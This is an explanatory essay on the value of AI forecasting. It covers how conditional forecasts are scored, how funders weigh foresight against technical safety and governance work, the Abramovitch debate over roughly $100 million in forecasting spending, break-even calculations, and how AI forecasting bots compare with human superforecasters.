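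But a forecaster with a stake in AI can still be right, and people with no connection to AI companies often know the least about them, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular claim serves the forecaster's interests. A company that says its models will soon transform the economy deserves some scepticism, because the claim helps it sell shares. The same company is more believable when it admits that it couldn't fully control a model in testing, since that could drive customers away. Forecasters can help by publishing their funding, investments and scored predictions, so that readers can see whether their errors tend to favour whoever pays them.

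### Wording a forecast that is meant to change events

A forecaster who hopes people will act on a warning can say what will happen "if there is no deliberate slowdown". The forecast is then scored only if no slowdown comes. In his short speech to the Senate, Kokotajlo gave his 50% without that condition.

He could split his figure into three probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown by the end of 2028, a 60% chance that companies automate AI research by then if there is no slowdown, and a 10% chance that they do if there is one. The overall probability of automation is still 50% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), but a senator can now see that the forecaster thinks a slowdown would make a large difference. Whatever the Senate decides, one of the two conditional forecasts will apply and can be scored.

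A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development has to define a slowdown as precisely as the event it predicts. Otherwise, if the event doesn't happen by the predicted date, the forecaster can point to some delayed model and call it a slowdown. The forecast could define a slowdown as OpenAI and Anthropic each using less than 20% of their computing power for AI research for a full year, and an auditor chosen in advance could check the figures. It also needs a rule for partial slowdowns, such as one company cutting back while the other carries on.

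An honest forecaster can look bad even when each forecast states its condition precisely. Suppose a forecaster warns about 100 different dangers. Without a slowdown, half of them have an 80% chance of causing a disaster and half have a 20% chance, but the forecaster can't tell them apart and gives each a 50% chance if there is no slowdown. Governments later learn more, and slow down in 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the mild ones. The cases without a slowdown are then 5 serious ones, with 4 disasters on average, and 45 mild ones, with 9. Only 13 of these 50 warnings come true, or 26%, so the forecaster seems to have exaggerated the danger by about a factor of two.

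The 50% was a good estimate of what would happen if governments did nothing in *any* of the cases, while the 26% covers only the cases where they chose to do nothing. An official deciding whether to act needs the first number, but ordinary scoring compares forecasts with the second. Forecasters can narrow the gap by judging whether governments acted over a short period, before they learn much more, and by adding predictions that resolve before anyone can respond. The method works best for warnings about the next few months that concern a known decision, such as whether a company releases a particular model.

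## Whether foresight deserves money and people ahead of other research

Foresight research can lower the risk from AI and still be a poor use of money if the same amount spent elsewhere would lower it more. A charity that pays for a forecasting panel can't spend that grant on studying deception in AI models.

### How funders rank research

Many funders compare problems by *scale* (how much good it would do to solve the problem), *tractability* (how much of it extra work would solve) and *neglectedness* (how few resources it already has). Multiplied in that order, they give the effect of the next dollar:

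$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}.$$

Suppose that solving a problem completely would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and that 10% more resources would solve 1% of it. If the field gets $100 million a year, an extra $10 million lowers the risk by 0.05 points. If the field gets $1 billion, the same $10 million lowers the risk by only 0.005 points.

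Nobody has reliable numbers for AI, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Work | Scale | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Could lower the risk under any strategy | Quick experiments on today's models, which may not carry over to stronger ones | AI companies pay for much of it |
| Governance | Affects how careful every developer has to be | Depends on politics and timing | Charitable funding is growing |
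| Evaluations | Limited to dangers that tests can reveal | Fast results, but tests soon go out of date | Companies, governments and nonprofits all do it |
| Foresight | Limited to the gain from choosing a better strategy | Short-range forecasts are easy to score, effects on decisions are not | Few dedicated funders |

Foresight can reduce risk only as far as the best available strategy allows, while technical research can make the strategies safer. In the earlier choice between strategies A and B, perfect knowledge of takeoff speed still left a 5.8% risk, and reducing it further would require making A or B safer.

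The strongest argument for funding foresight seems to be that it is neglected, but a field can be short of money because funders overlooked it or because they examined it and weren't impressed. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds. A month earlier, it had updated its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools to warn applicants to expect fewer grants than it had announced. QURI, a small group that built forecasting tools, said as it wound down that most effective altruist funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk.

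AI governance is doing better with funders. Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing in 2026, according to a call for proposals that Granted AI reproduces. EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund that puts technical safety and governance first and lists forecasting among the areas that support them.

Ranking whole fields can mislead funders, because each additional grant goes to a particular project. Through its Project Tailwind programme, Coefficient Giving looks for people to start organisations around AI safety problems that "no one owns". A funder could likewise ask which foresight questions nobody is working on.

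### The dispute over $100 million

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (Abramovitch, 2026) appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Marcus Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction-market site Manifold for about a year, so he had some reason to want forecasting skill to be valuable. He estimated that funders in the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he could find no case where it had demonstrably improved an important decision. Other spending had visible results, such as freeing hens from cages and saving the roughly 200,000 lives he credited to the Against Malaria Foundation.

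He thought the field had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it, as blockchain enthusiasts did. He argued that if forecasts were so useful, funders would hire teams of forecasters to answer important questions, but most of the money went to platforms and software. He also suspected that people overrate forecasting because it is fun, and because moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge.

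A funder can defend a run of failures as *hits-based giving*, in which most grants achieve little and a rare hit makes up for the rest. Abramovitch replied that anyone who bets this way has to stop if the hits don't come. How soon they should stop depends on how rare hits are expected to be. If 5% of grants were hits, a funder would still see none in 40 grants about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), so that record would be a bad sign but wouldn't prove that the approach had failed. Hits can also stay secret, and the Forecasting Research Institute says this is true of some of its influence on companies and security agencies.

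Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, shared many of these concerns. He said that forecasting research still had "a ton of flaws" and that he was unsure whether it would have enough impact. But he thought the institute's work should be compared with think tank research and public measurement, such as that of Epoch AI or the statistics site Our World in Data, rather than with work on hens and malaria. The benefits of such research and measurement are spread thinly over many readers, and he had been disappointed by most attempts to measure them too. He also said that governments and charities spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations to trust.

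His comparison also answers Abramovitch's point about hiring forecasters. A hedge fund pays for a good forecast because it keeps the profit. A forecast that helps every government prepare earns no one such a profit, so it could be valuable even if nobody would buy it.

One reader noticed that Rosenberg's defence depended almost entirely on its examples about AI. That would make forecasting a branch of AI safety, so it would have to outperform other AI safety spending, which is much harder. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Most of the institute's money goes to AI, and he wants "AI measurement" to be a funding area alongside governance and technical safety.

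If saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, then $100 million saves 20,000 people. Spending that money on AI safety would save the same number on average if it lowered the chance that all eight billion people die by 0.00025 percentage points. Almost any AI safety work that achieves anything does at least that well on paper, so beating bed nets is no reason to choose forecasting over a study of deception in AI models.

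The two sides didn't agree on how much money was at stake either:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nearly $100 million in total | Abramovitch's estimate for the movement, which he said he had not yet added up grant by grant |
| About $25 million a year | Abramovitch's estimate, including forecasting grants from funds with other names |
| About $10 million a year | A critic's estimate of spending from money meant for AI and the long-term future, counting *AI 2027* and METR |
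| $15.9 million in 2025 | Grants by Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone, according to a forum member |

The 2025 figure suggests that $10 million is a low total, though the fund also supported forecasting on other subjects. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. METR mainly tests AI systems, so anyone who counts its budget as forecasting must also count its measurements among the benefits. None of these sums is large by the standards of the biggest funders. Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell recently gave $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation in a single grant.

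### Which kinds of foresight the critics have in mind

Much of Abramovitch's evidence concerns platforms on which many people each spend a little time on a question. In a comment on the post, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed that this kind of forecasting has a poor record, but he was much more enthusiastic about long investigations such as *AI 2027*, which he values mainly for new ways of thinking about the problem. Abramovitch objected to *AI 2027* because he expected its predictions to fail and make people who worry about AI look silly.

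Another superforecaster, who works for a charity that funds forecasting, thought further spending on accuracy was probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. When he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed saw the forecasts as a by-product. They valued having to ask useful questions, break their reasoning into steps and find out where colleagues disagreed.

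The former British Treasury adviser who wrote *Why forecasting fails decision makers* came to a similar view from working in government. He now directs the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops, and says forecasting becomes useful when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. He complains that funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and reports that few officials read. The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials both wanted his workshops at one point, but he couldn't find money to last the six months that procurement would take. He has an obvious interest in funders paying for workshops, but his example is a good illustration of what additional funding could do. A small grant might have put existing methods to use, while another platform would have competed with several others.

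Private investors have put billions of dollars into each of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, so donors have little reason to fund another general-purpose market. But traders have no reason to explain their forecasts, and markets are poor at predicting distant or very unlikely events. Rosenberg's institute pays experts to answer questions about such events.

People may be scarcer than money. Abramovitch guessed that the movement had put thousands of person-years into forecasting, including evenings spent on Manifold. His opponents replied that forecasting contests help talented people get noticed, citing Lifland and Joel Becker, a top Manifold trader who went on to work on METR's studies of AI and productivity. Those people might have done well without the contests. Some foresight work takes little time. The organiser of two yearly surveys, in which hundreds of people predict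 AI progress, spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that helpers added 20 to 60 more, but he still considered running it a borderline decision.

### Estimating the danger or reducing it

An older version of the argument concerns a prize that the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced in 2022. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of how likely AGI was by 2043 and by 2100, and of how likely a loss of control was to ruin humanity's future if AGI arrived by 2070. The fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022.

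*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* objected that someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer, and that a large forecasting prize could draw researchers away from looking for solutions. It also pointed out that a cheap, working alignment method would greatly change the probabilities of the fund offering the prize, so the prize was not only for forecasting.

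It also borrowed Amdahl's law from computing, which limits how much a system gains when engineers speed up one part of it. If a part takes a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times faster. If deciding what to work on takes 5% of a field's effort, even instant decisions speed up the field by only about 5%. But the analogy leaves out the main reason to forecast, which is to change what happens in the other 95%. If half of that effort goes to the wrong problem, a correct forecast that redirects it could double the useful work.

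A better argument in the essay is that working on a problem teaches people more about forecasting questions than forecasting teaches them about the problem. This seems right for alignment, since researchers who try to align models probably learn more about how hard alignment is than a panel that discusses their results. Funding technical safety research can therefore produce some foresight as well.

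Readers replied that the prize could be valuable to the fund. If the fund learned that the danger was much greater than it had thought, it might spend almost everything on AI. For a fund that gives away, say, $100 million a year, $1.5 million would be a modest price for that discovery. Another reader, a forecaster, said that he uses probabilities to weed out bad models of the world, and that estimates of nuclear risk had affected some decisions.

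The essay eventually concludes that the general arguments matter less than the details of each case, but that forecasting is wasteful if a funder's estimates already favour direct work and no likely evidence would change that. For example, a government that puts the chance of a rapid takeoff at 70%, and knows of no study that could bring its estimate below the 25% threshold, should stop paying for forecasts of takeoff and start negotiating. Forecasts would be much more useful to a government at 30%, because new evidence could more easily move its estimate below the threshold.

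### A break-even test

A funder can combine these considerations in one inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that the research changes a major choice, $\Delta$ the average fall in the risk of catastrophe when it does, and $B$ the fall in risk that the same money would buy elsewhere. Foresight is the better use of the money if

$$p\,\Delta > B.$$

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a $10 million research programme might persuade a government to switch from B to A, which would lower the risk by 3 percentage points, and $10 million of technical safety work would lower it by 0.01 points. To match the safety work, the programme needs at least a 1 in 300 chance of causing the switch. If some changed decisions are mistakes, so that the average reduction in risk is only 1.5 points, it needs at least a 1 in 150 chance.

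The next table gives the break-even chance for other assumptions. A fall of 0.3 points might represent a choice by one company among several.

| What $10 million buys elsewhere | Choice lowers risk by 3 points | Choice lowers risk by 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 0.01 points | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.1 points | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3 |

Nobody knows which row is right, so the inequality can't settle the dispute, but it does show what each side has to believe. Someone who expects foresight to influence only single companies, and who thinks technical safety research is productive, should reject most forecasting grants. But a foresight programme that is very unlikely to change anything can still be worth supporting for someone who thinks more money would barely speed up technical research.

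$p$ has to be the chance that the *extra* money changes the outcome. If a government would have changed course anyway, or another group would have published the same finding, the grant deserves little credit. So a sixth forecasting platform could be a waste even if the first was an excellent investment.

Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small probability by a large benefit, because people are bad at estimating small probabilities. He has a point, since hardly anyone could tell a 1 in 300 chance from a 1 in 3,000 chance. An economist in the forum discussion suggested asking instead what share of an organisation's spending is informed by forecasts, and how much they improve it. If forecasts inform 10% of a $1 billion budget and make that part 10% more effective, they are worth $10 million a year. An organisation can check the share from its own records, which makes this a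 better test for ordinary grant-making. It is less suitable for a treaty, where one rare decision accounts for most of the value.

### How short timelines change the answer

If transformative AI is close, a study has less time to influence decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is due to run until late 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers before then, so the panel's later rounds could come too late for the most important decisions. The early rounds can still help, and an existing panel can answer an urgent question in weeks.

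Short timelines also make a bad choice more harmful, since there may be no chance to correct it. If $q$ is the chance that the findings arrive in time, the test becomes $q\,p\,\Delta > B$. Suppose shorter timelines cut $q$ from 80% to 40% but raise $\Delta$, the difference between a good and a bad choice, from 1 point to 3. The left side then rises from 0.8$p$ to 1.2$p$, which makes foresight 50% more valuable.

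Short timelines also change the value of other research, favouring quick projects of every kind over slow ones. A theory of alignment that needs ten years of work loses most of its value if only three years remain, while a test for a dangerous ability that researchers can finish in two months loses very little. Within foresight, short timelines favour a two-month study for a pending decision, or better measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research, over a new institution that needs years to earn a reputation.

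### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting systems, or bots, on short-range questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series of results, where a score of 0 means a tie.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
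|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best people are still ahead individually, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. It also matters which bots a user trusts, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

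The professionals answered only 99 of the questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, so neither 2026 comparison could detect a small difference in skill. But ForecastBench, a separate test, gave a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems.

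Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that result in *Not So Fast*. It says AI hasn't matched the superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that a system that copies market prices will overreact whenever the market does. That is a real weakness, but the large leads over AI that the article cites for Metaculus' professional forecasters had disappeared by spring.

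The main change for funders is the price of forecasts. Hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars per problem and take weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If a $10 million programme cost $100,000 instead, the break-even chance in the main example would fall from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. Organisations should then use many more forecasts, but charities would have less reason to pay people to make routine ones.

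Even writing the questions is becoming easier to automate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes varied questions and later determines the answers, without relying on regular data such as share prices. Choosing the questions that matter is harder, and the language models that Dai and colleagues tested did this barely better than chance. People who build forecasting tools told the Swift Centre's director that officials want help finding the right questions more than they want probabilities.

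Abramovitch, by contrast, argued that if AI will soon do the forecasting cheaply, people can relax and leave it to the machines. That works for routine forecasts, but someone still has to find out where the machines fail. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved since then but still trail the best superforecasters.

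Policymakers need to know what a policy would *cause*, which is harder still. In the earlier example, a treaty with no effect seemed to halve the risk, because cautious governments were more likely to sign. A forecaster can remove the illusion by asking about each kind of government separately. If $a$ is the policy and $z$ is the kind of government, the risk that the policy would produce is

$$\sum_z P(\text{catastrophe}\mid a,z)\,P(z).$$

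Cautious governments face a 3% risk and reckless ones 11%, whether or not they sign the treaty. Since the two kinds are equally common, the overall risk is 7% either way. Real cases have more than one hidden factor. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to assess but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this, Alexander reports, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster omits a factor that matters, and noticing the omission takes knowledge of the subject.

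The institute is testing causal forecasts on the strategy game *Freeciv* because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Repeating this many times shows the decision's effects, which nobody can observe in real politics. A system that fails in the game probably shouldn't advise on treaties, though one that succeeds could still fail with real governments.

AI forecasters' good record does not extend to AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. A donor can now get a cheap and fairly reliable forecast on most short-range political questions, but not yet on AI progress, which matters most for choosing a safer path.
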